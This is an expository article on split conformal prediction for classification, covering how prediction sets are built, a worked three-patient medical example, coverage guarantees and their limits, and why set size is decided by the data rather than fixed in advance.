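# Why the size of conformal prediction sets cannot be fixed in advance, and why that matters in high-stakes classification

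## Prediction sets and how split conformal prediction builds them

A classifier is a program that assigns each case a label from a fixed list, such as a diagnosis for a scan or a species for a photograph. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that turns the output of any classifier into a prediction set, which is a list of labels for one case instead of a single label. The user chooses an error probability α, called the miscoverage level. The probability that a set contains the true label, called the coverage, is at least 1 − α, so α = 0.05 gives coverage of at least 95%.

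With the standard technique, the user cannot choose the set size (the number of labels in the set) in advance. One patient may get a singleton (a set with exactly one label), the next four diagnoses and a third none. A doctor who has time to check only two diagnoses may care more about the length of the list than about the 95% coverage. The obvious alternative is a top-k set, which contains the k labels that the classifier ranks highest, with k the same for every case. This fixes the size in advance but does not guarantee any particular coverage.

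### What a classifier's probabilities are worth

For each case, a typical neural network computes one raw number for each of the K labels, z₁, …, z_K. A formula called softmax then turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1, giving label i the value exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)). These values look like probabilities, and people tend to treat them that way.

Often they shouldn't. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual test: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. A classifier that passes this test at every level of confidence is calibrated. They compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on the same image collection. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep one was more accurate, but its confidence ran well above its accuracy. Part of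 the explanation lies in how training works. Once a large network gets nearly all of its training cases right, it can still improve its training score by raising its confidence in those answers, and nothing in that process keeps the confidence honest on new cases. (Guo and colleagues found that miscalibration grew with the depth and width of the network, though they stop short of claiming a cause.)

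Temperature scaling is a simple repair that rescales all the raw numbers by one constant fitted on held-out data. It worked surprisingly well in their tests. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that even after this correction, calibration error rose for every model tested when the new data differed from the training data.

If a classifier's probabilities were perfect, one could build a 95% prediction set by listing the labels from most to least likely and stopping when their probabilities added up to 95%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes this rule and points out that it misses its target in practice because the probabilities are inaccurate. Conformal prediction still uses the probabilities, but first checks them against cases with known answers.

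A prediction set lists the labels that remain plausible for a case, even though each case has exactly one true label. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) argue in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that most classification tasks contain ambiguous cases, and that an ordinary classifier has to commit to a single label even for those.

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives a medical example with four possible diseases. An ordinary classifier predicts disease B. A probabilistic one gives B a 75% chance, which is more useful if the 75% is calibrated. A conformal predictor returns {B, D} at the 95% level, and the doctor can order the test that distinguishes B from D. Bellotti and Zhao interpret this as a 95% probability that the patient has B or D, which is a bit too strong. The 95% is marginal coverage, an average over all cases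 and calibration sets, so it is not guaranteed for any one patient or group.

### The procedure

Split conformal prediction is the version most people use. It takes a pile of labelled cases and goes through five steps.

1. Train the classifier on one part of the labelled cases, then leave it alone.
2. Hold out n other labelled cases that played no part in the training. These are the calibration set.
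3. Give each calibration case a score: 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true label.
4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold.
5. For a new case, compute 1 minus the probability of every label, and return all labels whose score is at or below the threshold.

A score, called a "nonconformity score" in the literature, measures how badly a label fits a case according to the classifier. If the classifier gave the true diagnosis a probability of 0.95, the score is 0.05. If it gave the true diagnosis a probability of 0.10, the score is 0.90. The calibration scores record how far the classifier's probabilities for the true labels fell short of 1 on cases not used to train it, and the threshold is a value that few of these scores exceed.

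Step 4 uses n+1 because it counts the new case along with the n calibration cases, and the proof of coverage depends on this. The n+1 also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With α = 0.05 and fewer than 19 calibration cases, the position in step 4 is larger than n. No score has that position, so the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains every label. With α = 0.01, the minimum is 99 cases. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 500.

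The procedure assumes nothing about the classifier's quality, but it does require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. This holds when all the cases are drawn independently from the same population, but generally fails when the calibration cases come from one hospital and the new patients from a quite different one.

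The score in step 3 is the basic one, and *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) calls it the canonical score for classification. Many researchers call it LAC, for "least ambiguous classifier", after the work of Sadinle and colleagues, who proved that when the probabilities are exactly right, a single cut-off on them gives the smallest average set size for a given coverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call it the high-probability score and define it as minus the probability, rather than 1 minus the probability. This shifts every score by the same amount, so the sets stay the same. Other scores spread the labels differently over easy and hard cases.

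### Three patients

Suppose a classifier distinguishes six diagnoses, the calibration set has n = 19 patients, and the user wants 90% coverage, so α = 0.1. Sorted from smallest to largest, the 19 scores might be these:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.23, 0.28, 0.34, 0.41, 0.47, 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.80, 0.93

Since (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is 0.80. A label enters the set if 1 minus its probability is at most 0.80, meaning its probability is at least 0.20. This rule can now be applied to three new patients.

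| Patient | Probabilities of diagnoses 1 to 6 | Prediction set | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | {1} | 1 |
| B | 0.34, 0.27, 0.22, 0.08, 0.06, 0.03 | {1, 2, 3} | 3 |
| C | 0.19, 0.18, 0.17, 0.16, 0.15, 0.15 | { } | 0 |

Patient A is the easy case. For patient B, the classifier does not clearly separate three diagnoses, and the set lists all three. The set for patient C is empty because no diagnosis reaches 0.20, although one might expect a long list when the classifier is highly uncertain about the diagnosis.

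### Empty sets

With the basic score, a set is empty when the highest probability is below the cut-off. The probabilities of six labels add up to 1, so they cannot all be below one sixth, or about 0.167. A cut-off at or below that level therefore never produces an empty set. Patient C's highest probability lies between 0.167 and 0.20.

An empty set is always wrong, since the patient has one of the six diagnoses, so it counts as one of the errors that α allows. If 5% of sets are empty and overall coverage is 90%, the non-empty sets contain the true label about 94.7% of the time (0.90 divided by 0.95).

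Sadinle and colleagues list three situations that produce empty sets: a large α, classes that lie far apart, and anomalous cases that fit none of the classes. In the first two, the patient need not be unusual. When a classifier is very good and the user asks for only modest coverage, nearly all the calibration scores are small, so the threshold drops and cases that are merely less clear than usual get empty sets. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) reports an extreme example on a breast cancer dataset with two labels. Almost 19% of the sets were empty and none held both labels, while the singletons were very rarely wrong. By contrast, *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025), which applies the basic score to particle physics at 90% coverage, reports mostly singletons and a low rate of empty sets.

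One way to handle an empty set is to look at other coverage levels, as Gammerman and Vovk (2008) advise in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*. They treat an empty set as a warning that the case is unusual, and they think it is a mistake to concentrate on only one level. Their example is a real patient with acute abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. At 90% the set held only dyspepsia, the correct diagnosis. At 95% the set also included cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), and at 99% it grew to five diagnoses.

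At 95% coverage, the threshold rises to the 19th score, 0.93, so each prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.07. Patient A's set still contains one diagnosis and patient B's grows from three to four, but patient C's goes from empty to all six. Neither the empty set nor the full set helps the doctor choose a treatment, though both fairly reflect that the classifier cannot distinguish between the diagnoses for patient C.

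Gammerman and Vovk also use a single number, called credibility, to measure how unusual a case is. For each label, the new case's score is pooled with the n calibration scores, and the label's p-value is the share of these n+1 scores that are at least as large as the new one. Credibility is the highest p-value among the labels. It is 15/20, or 0.75, for patient A and 2/20, or 0.10, for patient C, whose prediction set is empty once α reaches 0.10.

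Another common response is to hand the case to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), which deals with yes-or-no decisions, automates the decision when the set holds one label and sends the case to an expert when the set is empty or holds both. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) also treats both kinds of set as a refusal to predict, but distinguishes an empty set, which reflects too little confidence in any label, from a two-label set, which reflects too much confidence in both. It seems worth telling the expert which kind of set the case produced.

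Some users go further and read an empty set as a sign that the case belongs to no known class. The evidence for this is mixed. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) applied the basic score to the spectra of short-lived events in the sky, including some from classes that the classifier had never seen. (The paper calls this score APS, a name that most of the literature uses for a different score.) At α = 0.20, 40% of the unfamiliar spectra got an empty set, which the paper takes as a strong signal of "probably not any known class". But at α = 0.10, 77.5% of them got a singleton, which is a confident wrong answer. An empty set may therefore be a good reason to suspect an unknown class, but a non-empty set is weak evidence that the class is known.

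The last option is to get rid of empty sets. Sadinle and colleagues propose two ways, the simpler of which fills each empty set with an ordinary classifier's answer, usually the top label. This cannot lower coverage, and it raises the average set size by at most the share of sets that were empty. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) measured the effect on molecule data with a 90% coverage target. In a random split where 2.6% of sets were empty, coverage rose from 0.906 to 0.930, so the added label must have been right about nine times in ten. This accuracy may not carry over to patients like C, because the study used a different score with a random element, which can leave even an easy case with an empty set.

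These figures do not show that filling an empty set can hide the classifier's uncertainty. Patient C would now get the set {1}, the same as patient A, although the classifier gave that diagnosis a probability of 0.19 for patient C and 0.90 for patient A. The sets alone would not let the doctor distinguish the two cases. The second method of Sadinle and colleagues partly avoids this by gradually lowering the cut-offs until no set is empty. In the example, a common cut-off of one sixth would leave no patient with an empty set. Patient C would then get three diagnoses, while patients A and B would keep the sets they had. Sadinle and colleagues recommend this method when finding the ambiguous cases matters, as it usually does in medicine.

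### Where the method came from

Conformal prediction grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators in the late 1990s. Vovk had been a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, who studied what it means for a finite sequence to look random. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the nonconformity score comes from that work: an item that stands out from an otherwise regular sequence is a poor fit, as a wrong label is.

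*Learning by Transduction*, by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998), was the first paper and dealt with two labels. The method added the new case to the training data under each label in turn, trained a classifier each time, and measured how strange the case looked. The measure was what statisticians now call an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the assumption under test holds, so that large values count against the assumption. Gammerman and colleagues gave the example of a £1 ticket winning £100 in a supposedly fair lottery, which would make one start to doubt that the lottery was fair. In a test on 100 handwritten digits, the method made five errors, while an ordinary classifier of the same type made one.

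A year later Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999), in *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*, switched to p-values based on ranks, and the accuracy now matched that of ordinary classifiers. They also showed that low credibility can signal an error even when confidence is high. On another set of 100 digits, the method made three errors, all with credibility below 5% and confidence of 95% or more.

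Both versions were slow because they restarted all computations for every new case. Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002), solved this by splitting the data. They trained once on one part, computed the scores once on the other, and reused both for every new case. They were predicting numbers, such as house prices, but the same split works for labels. Setting aside calibration cases leaves fewer for training, but Papadopoulos and colleagues judged the loss in quality to be minor compared with the gain in speed. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while writing a book on the subject with Vovk. Wide interest came later, mostly in the last ten years or so, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

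## What the coverage guarantee says and why it holds

The guarantee that coverage is at least 1 − α follows from exchangeability by a short counting argument. Setting α = 0.05 does not guarantee 95% coverage for any particular patient, disease or hospital.

### Exchangeability and independence

Each Z is a case together with its label. A list (Z₁, …, Zₘ) is exchangeable if it has the same distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(m)) for every permutation σ. For example, a sick patient followed by two healthy ones must be as likely as two healthy patients followed by a sick one.

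Exchangeable cases need not be independent. Cases are independent when knowing some of them gives no information about the others. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two values that can each be 0 or 1. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have probability 1/8 each, and the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have probability 3/8 each. Swapping the two values leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the values are exchangeable. But if the first value is 0, the second is 1 with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2, so they are not independent. When a hospital draws patient records at random from a finite pile without putting any back, the draws are also exchangeable but not independent.

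Cases can also be independent without being exchangeable. For example, the calibration patients might come from one hospital and the new patient from a very different one, with all of them chosen independently. The new patient, who is last in the list, then has a different distribution from the rest, so reordering the list changes its joint distribution.

Exchangeability fails when something changes between calibration and use, for example when a clinic buys a new scanner or a hospital adopts a classifier that another hospital calibrated. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a severe case, in which models for chronic kidney disease were calibrated on one public dataset and then applied to MIMIC, a database of hospital records. The target coverage was 90%, but actual coverage fell from 97% on the original data to between 22%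 and 25% on MIMIC. Two of the models still returned singletons for at least 99% of the new patients, so roughly three quarters of those patients got a single wrong label. The study sensibly recommends treating such a drop in coverage as an alarm, but the drop can be detected only if someone eventually learns the true diagnoses.

The set sizes alone may not reveal the problem, and they didn't with the kidney models. *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022) also found that coverage failed much more often on images from an outside hospital, but its sets grew, and many more of them contained all four density classes, so a doctor would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

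### The proof

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new case's true label. In practice Sₙ₊₁ is unknown, but the proof depends only on its rank among the n+1 scores. None of these n+1 cases was used in training, so the same fixed rule scores all of them, and the scores are therefore exchangeable if the cases are.

We assume for now that no two scores are equal, so sorting all n+1 of them from smallest to largest puts exactly one score in each position. By exchangeability, each score has the same chance, 1/(n+1), of being in any given position. The new score is therefore equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n+1.

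The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. If the new score has rank k or lower among all n+1 scores, at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, so it does not exceed the threshold. If its rank is higher than k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so it does exceed the threshold. The true label therefore enters the set exactly when the new score has one of the k lowest ranks, and the probability of this is k/(n+1). Because of the rounding, k is at least (n+1)(1−α) and less than (n+1)(1−α) + 1. Dividing by n+1 gives

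1 − α ≤ k/(n+1) < 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

In the example with 19 calibration patients and α = 0.1, k is 18 and the coverage is 18/20, or exactly 0.90. The set misses the true diagnosis only if the new patient's score is the largest or second largest of the 20 scores. With 20 calibration patients, k rises to 19 and the coverage is 19/21, or about 0.905.

The formula uses n+1 because the threshold must cover slightly more than 90% of the calibration cases, to make up for the new case not being among them. With 20 patients, setting the threshold at the 18th score would cover exactly 90% of the calibration cases, but coverage for a new patient would be 18/21, or about 0.857, which is below the 90% target.

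Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, but they can push it above the usual upper limit, so Angelopoulos and colleagues add the probability of a tie to that limit. If a useless classifier gives all six diagnoses a probability of 1/6 for every patient, all scores are equal and every label is at the threshold. Every set then contains all six diagnoses, so coverage is 100% whatever level the user asked for.

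The argument works for any classifier that is fixed before calibration. This condition is easy to violate by accident. If the classifier was trained on the calibration cases, their scores will tend to be too small, because classifiers usually do better on cases they were trained on. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention a subtler mistake, which is to train two models, keep the one with the lower error on the calibration set, and then calibrate it on the same set. The guarantee no longer applies because the model was chosen for its performance on the calibration cases but not on the new case.

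### How many cases the guarantee needs

With 8 calibration cases, the new score is the largest of the nine with probability 1/9, or about 11%. Even a threshold at the largest calibration score would miss the true label more than 10% of the time, so the procedure has to return every label to guarantee 90% coverage. In general, a finite threshold requires 1/(n+1) ≤ α, or n ≥ 1/α − 1. For α = 0.1 the minimum is 9 cases, and the same formula gives the earlier minimums of 19 and 99.

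Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee still holds below these minimums, because the prediction set then includes every label and so must contain the correct one. If there are six possible diagnoses, the set lists all six and doesn't help identify which one the patient has.

### One patient, one disease, one set size

Because the guarantee is only marginal, coverage can be very uneven across patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could have 95% marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25. If 5% of the patients are under 25, coverage of 0% for them and 100% for everyone else averages to 95%.

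The same can happen with diseases. Suppose 90% of patients have a common disease, for which coverage is 95%, and 10% have a rare one, for which coverage is 45%. Average coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, so the guarantee holds even though the sets omit the rare disease for 55% of the patients who have it. If the rare disease later spreads to 30% of patients, average coverage falls to 0.80, even if the classifier and the appearance of both diseases stay the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrated this effect by resampling its test images to change the mix of classes. Coverage met the target on the original mix but not on the new one. The paper recommends weighting the calibration set to match the expected mix, if the hospital knows that mix from past records.

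Coverage also differs between sets of different sizes, since an empty set is always wrong and a full set is always right. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 600 get singletons, 300 get three diagnoses and 100 get all six. The sets might contain the true diagnosis for 516 patients in the first group, 284 in the second and all 100 in the third. Overall coverage is then 90%, but the singletons are right only 86% of the time. A doctor who assumes that a singleton has a 90% chance of being right would be overconfident, and singletons are the sets that doctors are most likely to act on without further tests.

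### Why coverage for every patient is out of reach

Vladimir Vovk showed in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) that a method usually cannot guarantee what we would like, which is at least 90% coverage for each possible patient, whatever the population looks like. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a proof that needs very little mathematics.

Suppose such a method exists. Patient records contain continuous measurements, such as blood values, so no exact record is likely to occur twice. Let x be one record and y any diagnosis, however implausible. Imagine a second population that matches the real one, except that one patient in a million has record x and diagnosis y. Everyone with record x there has diagnosis y, so the method's set for x must contain y with probability at least 90%.

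But 1,000 calibration cases from the second population will almost always look like 1,000 cases from the real one, because the chance that they include even one of the special patients is at most 1 in 1,000. The method can't distinguish the two populations, so its set for x must contain y at least 89.9% of the time in the real population as well. This figure approaches 90% as the special patients become rarer.

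Since y could be any diagnosis, each of the six must be in the set for x with a probability of at least 90%, so the set contains at least 5.4 diagnoses on average. Returning all six diagnoses 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise would do equally well without any data. The result applies to every population with continuous inputs, even well-behaved ones, because the method must also guarantee coverage in strange populations.

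If the input has only a few possible values, or if the user divides the patients into a few groups in advance, a separate threshold for each group gives coverage within each group. Calibrating each class separately likewise gives coverage within each disease. Each group or class then needs its own minimum number of calibration cases. With enough data, approximate coverage for individuals is also possible if similar patients have similar outcomes. This is often a reasonable assumption about the population, but conformal prediction is appealing because it requires no assumption beyond exchangeability.

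Barber and colleagues also looked for a compromise that guarantees 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, without naming the groups in advance. A crude way to achieve this is to raise marginal coverage to 99.5%. The sets are then wrong for at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if all the errors fall in one group of that size, its error rate is at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better, at least for numerical predictions like the blood pressure ranges, and 99.5% ranges are usually very wide.

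### The luck of the calibration set

The guaranteed coverage is also an average over calibration sets. But a hospital usually calibrates once and keeps its threshold. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that the coverage for future patients is then fixed but unknown to the hospital. A lucky calibration set gives 94% coverage and an unlucky one gives 83%.

The size of these swings depends only on n and k, provided that the cases are independent draws from one population and the scores have no ties. We can show this by replacing each calibration score with the share of the population whose scores are at or below it. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the classifier. The coverage is the threshold's share, so it behaves like the k-th smallest of n independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which has a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n+1),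 as in the proof, and its variance is k(n+1−k) / ((n+1)²(n+2)).

For a target of 90%, this gives the following values.

| Calibration cases (n) | Rank used (k) | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 19.7% |
| 19 | 18 | 0.900 | 0.065 | 19.8% |
| 50 | 46 | 0.902 | 0.041 | 11.2% |
| 200 | 181 | 0.900 | 0.021 | 1.5% |
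| 999 | 900 | 0.900 | 0.009 | under 0.001% |

All five rows satisfy the guarantee, but it controls only the mean of this distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) observes. With the 19 patients in the running example, there is about a 42% chance that actual coverage is below 90% and an 8% chance that it is below 80%. With 999 patients, coverage will almost certainly be within three percentage points of the target. The spread shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. Duchi's *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* proves bounds with the same rate and notes that nobody could even estimate a predictor's coverage more accurately than this from n cases.

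These figures require more than exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the distribution of the calibration scores must converge to the true distribution of scores as n grows, which may not happen if the cases depend on one another.

A user can reduce the risk of low coverage from an unlucky calibration set by choosing a higher-ranked calibration score as the threshold. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% sure that its actual coverage is at least 90%. With 29 calibration cases, it can use the largest score. Coverage is below 90% only if all 29 scores fall in the lowest 90% of the population, which has probability 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. But mean coverage then rises to 29/30, or nearly 97%, so the sets will usually be larger than 90% coverage requires. With 999 cases, a mean coverage below 92% is enough for the same assurance.

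### Does the guarantee mislead clinicians?

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025; journal version in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 2026) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the usual way of presenting the guarantee is dangerous in medicine. Researchers often advertise that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. Because labelled medical data are scarce, a clinician may conclude that a handful of cases is enough. According to Kladny and colleagues, the advertised coverage effectively depends on the clinic continually recalibrating with fresh cases, which no clinic will do.

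Their experiment used images of colon tissue in nine classes, two of them associated with colorectal cancer. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images and divided the rest into two parts. They drew many separate calibration sets of between 10 and 200 images from one part, then measured the coverage each set produced on the other. The target was 90%. Average coverage across calibration sets was above 90% at every size they showed, as the theory requires. But with 10 images, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. By their account, this shortfall disappeared only at 200 images.

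The numbers are surely right, because the Beta distribution predicts 19.7% for 10 images and 1.5% for 200. The results therefore aren't specific to colon tissue or this classifier, and any classifier without tied scores would give about the same ones. Vovk had published the relevant theory in 2012.

The claim about recalibration is a little too strong if taken literally, because the 90% is also correct for a clinic that calibrates once, as long as it is assessed before the clinic draws its cases. Calibrating only once changes how the errors cluster. If a hundred clinics each calibrate once with 10 cases, their average coverage will be about 91%, but around twenty will have coverage below 85% and will stay there without knowing it. The average doesn't help the patients of those twenty clinics much, so the practical worry remains.

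Kladny and colleagues are less convincing when they say that guarantees for a single calibration set become useful only when the set is very large. The formula they quote for such guarantees gives the same figures as the Beta distribution, so 200 cases provide a 98.5% chance of coverage above 85%. That may be enough for some clinics, but one that wants to be 95% sure of coverage above 89% would need roughly 2,400 cases. Clinics that can accept larger prediction sets can use the higher rank described above with as few as 29 cases. Kladny and colleagues acknowledge that their criticism does not generally apply to related methods built to control the risk of a bad calibration set. *Conformal Tradeoffs* offers a correction of this kind, and so does *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), which found the same problem with prediction intervals for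 numbers.

Another response is to use full conformal prediction, an older and slower version of the method that uses all the labelled cases for both training and calibration instead of setting some aside. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) recommends it for this reason, warning that coverage in a real deployment can fall below the target when a method makes poor use of its data. However, Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that full conformal prediction has no general guarantee for a single dataset. They constructed a score for which coverage drops to zero with a probability of about α. The score is contrived, and ordinary ones may behave well, but full conformal prediction lacks the reassurance that the Beta distribution provides for split conformal prediction.

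Kladny and colleagues tested a classifier, not clinicians, so we don't know whether clinicians misread the guarantee. The paper's advice is still good. A hospital that reports "90% coverage" should also report how many cases it calibrated on, because actual coverage can stray much further from 90% with 19 calibration cases than with 999.

### What the proof never uses

The proof compares only the true label's score with the threshold. It doesn't use the wrong labels' scores, which determine how many other labels enter the set, so it doesn't limit the set's size. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the same point about the upper limit on coverage, which keeps coverage from being far above the target but doesn't limit the number of labels. An excellent classifier and a terrible one can both have exactly 90% coverage, even if the first produces mostly single-label sets and the second produces sets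 containing nearly every diagnosis.

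## Why the data decide the size of the set

In *Backward Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) write that the size of a conformal prediction set is "entirely data-driven" and "cannot be controlled in advance". This is true once the user has chosen a coverage level, since split conformal prediction then leaves the user nothing else to adjust. Other methods can't guarantee small sets either, because in some populations small sets with high coverage are impossible.

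### Nothing left to adjust

In split conformal prediction, the user chooses a score and α and collects the calibration cases. The calibration scores then determine the threshold, and the set size is the number of labels with scores at or below it. Two hospitals can therefore use the same classifier, score and α and still get sets of very different sizes. In the earlier example with 19 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the threshold was the 18th smallest score, 0.80. Suppose a second hospital has the same α and number of calibration patients, but its patients are harder to diagnose and its 18th smallest score is 0.95. A diagnosis enters the set there if its probability is at least 0.05, compared with 0.20 at the first hospital. Patients with the same records as A, B and C would get these sets at the two hospitals.

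| Patient | Set with threshold 0.80 | Size | Set with threshold 0.95 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {1} | 1 | {1} | 1 |
| B | {1, 2, 3} | 3 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 5 |
| C | { } | 0 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | 6 |

Patient A still gets a singleton because the second most likely diagnosis has a probability of only 0.04. Patient B's set gains two diagnoses, and patient C's goes from empty to all six. The second hospital asked for 90% coverage, not longer lists, and the first hospital's threshold would probably have fallen short of that coverage on the second hospital's patients.

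The second hospital could shorten its lists by using a lower-ranked calibration score as the threshold, but it would lose the guarantee. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) points out that the conformal rank is already the smallest that reaches a coverage of 1 − α. With 19 patients, the 17th score gives only 85%.

Some scores make all the sets equally large, but the data still decide how large. One such score is the label's position in the classifier's ranking, which is 1 for the top label, 2 for the next, and so on. If the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores is 4, every new patient gets the classifier's top four diagnoses. The result is a top-k set in which k comes from the calibration data rather than from the user. At a hospital where the classifier ranks the true diagnosis first or second for at least 18 of the 19 calibration patients, the same procedure returns at most two diagnoses.

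A cruder score shows how much set size can depend on how the data happen to be split. It gives the classifier's predicted label a score of 0 and all other labels a score of 1. The threshold is then 0 or 1, so either every case gets one label or every case gets all of them. Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, tried this score on a six-class satellite-image dataset with a 90% target. They split the data at random 1,000 times, keeping the learning algorithm, the score and α the same, and found an average set size of 4.79. Since only sizes 1 and 6 are possible, about 76% of the splits must have given every image all six classes, and the other 24% gave every image one.

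### A population that defeats every method

Any method that guarantees coverage for all exchangeable data must be a conformal predictor with some score. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* gives a short proof of this known result, using a broad definition of conformal prediction that includes the slow versions. The result rules out other kinds of methods with the same guarantee, but it doesn't yet limit the set size, because the family of possible scores is enormous.

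A very simple population does limit it. Suppose there are K classes and each case's label comes from the roll of a fair K-sided die, so the input says nothing about the label. Whatever method builds the set, it can use only the new input, the calibration cases and perhaps some random numbers, and the new label is independent of all of these. If the set contains m labels, the chance that the true label is among them is therefore m/K. Averaging over all the sets a method might return gives

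coverage = (mean set size) / K.

Coverage of at least 1 − α thus requires a mean size of at least (1 − α)K. With 100 classes, 90% coverage takes at least 90 labels on average. A better classifier, more data, more computing power or knowing exactly how the die works wouldn't lower this minimum. A method that never returned more than ten of the 100 labels would have at most 10% coverage.

An identity in the same paper helps explain why. In any population, the mean set size equals K times the probability that the set contains a label picked uniformly at random. To keep its sets small, a method has to exclude random labels while keeping the true one. In the die population, the true label is itself a random label, so no method can distinguish the two.

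The die example matters, even though nobody would use a classifier to predict a roll, because a guarantee for every exchangeable population must hold for this one too. If a method guarantees 90% coverage without further assumptions and never returns more than m of 100 labels, then m must be at least 90.

Sets can also have to be large in less extreme populations. Suppose that 80% of patients have records that settle the diagnosis, while for the other 20% all 100 diagnoses are equally likely. A classifier can be right about 80% of the time, but to reach 90% coverage, the sets must contain the true diagnosis for half of the unclear patients. By the same proof, the sets for the unclear patients must then contain at least 50 diagnoses on average. A limit of ten diagnoses per patient would cap coverage at 82%.

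If the true diagnosis is among the classifier's top five labels for at least 95% of patients, a user can always use those five labels and get 95% coverage. But the user has to use labelled cases to establish that this condition holds, or take it on trust.

### Valid coverage with useless sets

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* also identifies, for any population, the method with the smallest average set size of any method with guaranteed coverage. It is a conformal predictor whose score is 1 divided by the label's true probability, with ties broken at random. In the die population all labels are equally likely, so all scores are tied and the set depends only on the random tie-breaking. The best possible method then returns all K labels with probability 1 − α and an empty set otherwise.

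This all-or-nothing method is the best possible for a die, but it has the same coverage in every other population. Le Bars and Humbert (2025), in *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression*, use it to show that an upper limit on coverage doesn't rule out useless sets, because its coverage is exactly 1 − α but its mean size is (1 − α)K. At a hospital where every patient's diagnosis is as clear as patient A's, it would still list all six diagnoses for 90% of patients and none for the rest.

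The method is a special case of split conformal prediction in which each patient gets one random number, which is used as the score for every diagnosis. With 19 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the new patient's number is at or below the threshold with probability 18/20. If it is, the set contains all six diagnoses; otherwise it is empty.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a similar method in which each label gets its own random score. The set is then a random sample of the labels, large enough to reach the target coverage. With 100 classes and a 90% target, each set contains about 90 labels. The sizes vary less than when every set contains either 0 or 100 labels, but the sets are just as useless.

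All of these methods could achieve 90% coverage, so Le Bars and Humbert recommend judging a method by whether its sets are as small as possible among those that reach the target coverage.

### The most that k labels can cover

Real populations lie somewhere between the die and a classifier that is always right. For each of them there is an exact limit on the coverage that k labels can give. Suppose we know the true probability of every label for every possible input x, and let p₍₁₎(x) be the largest of these probabilities, p₍₂₎(x) the next largest, and so on. For one case, the coverage of a set is the sum of its labels' probabilities. With at most k labels, the largest possible sum comes from the k most probable labels. Averaging over all cases gives

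best coverage with k labels = E[p₍₁₎(X) + … + p₍ₖ₎(X)].

In *Set-valued classification*, a survey of methods that predict sets of labels, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021) justify top-k sets on the grounds that no other sets of at most k labels have a lower error rate. They add that fixing k does not control that error rate.

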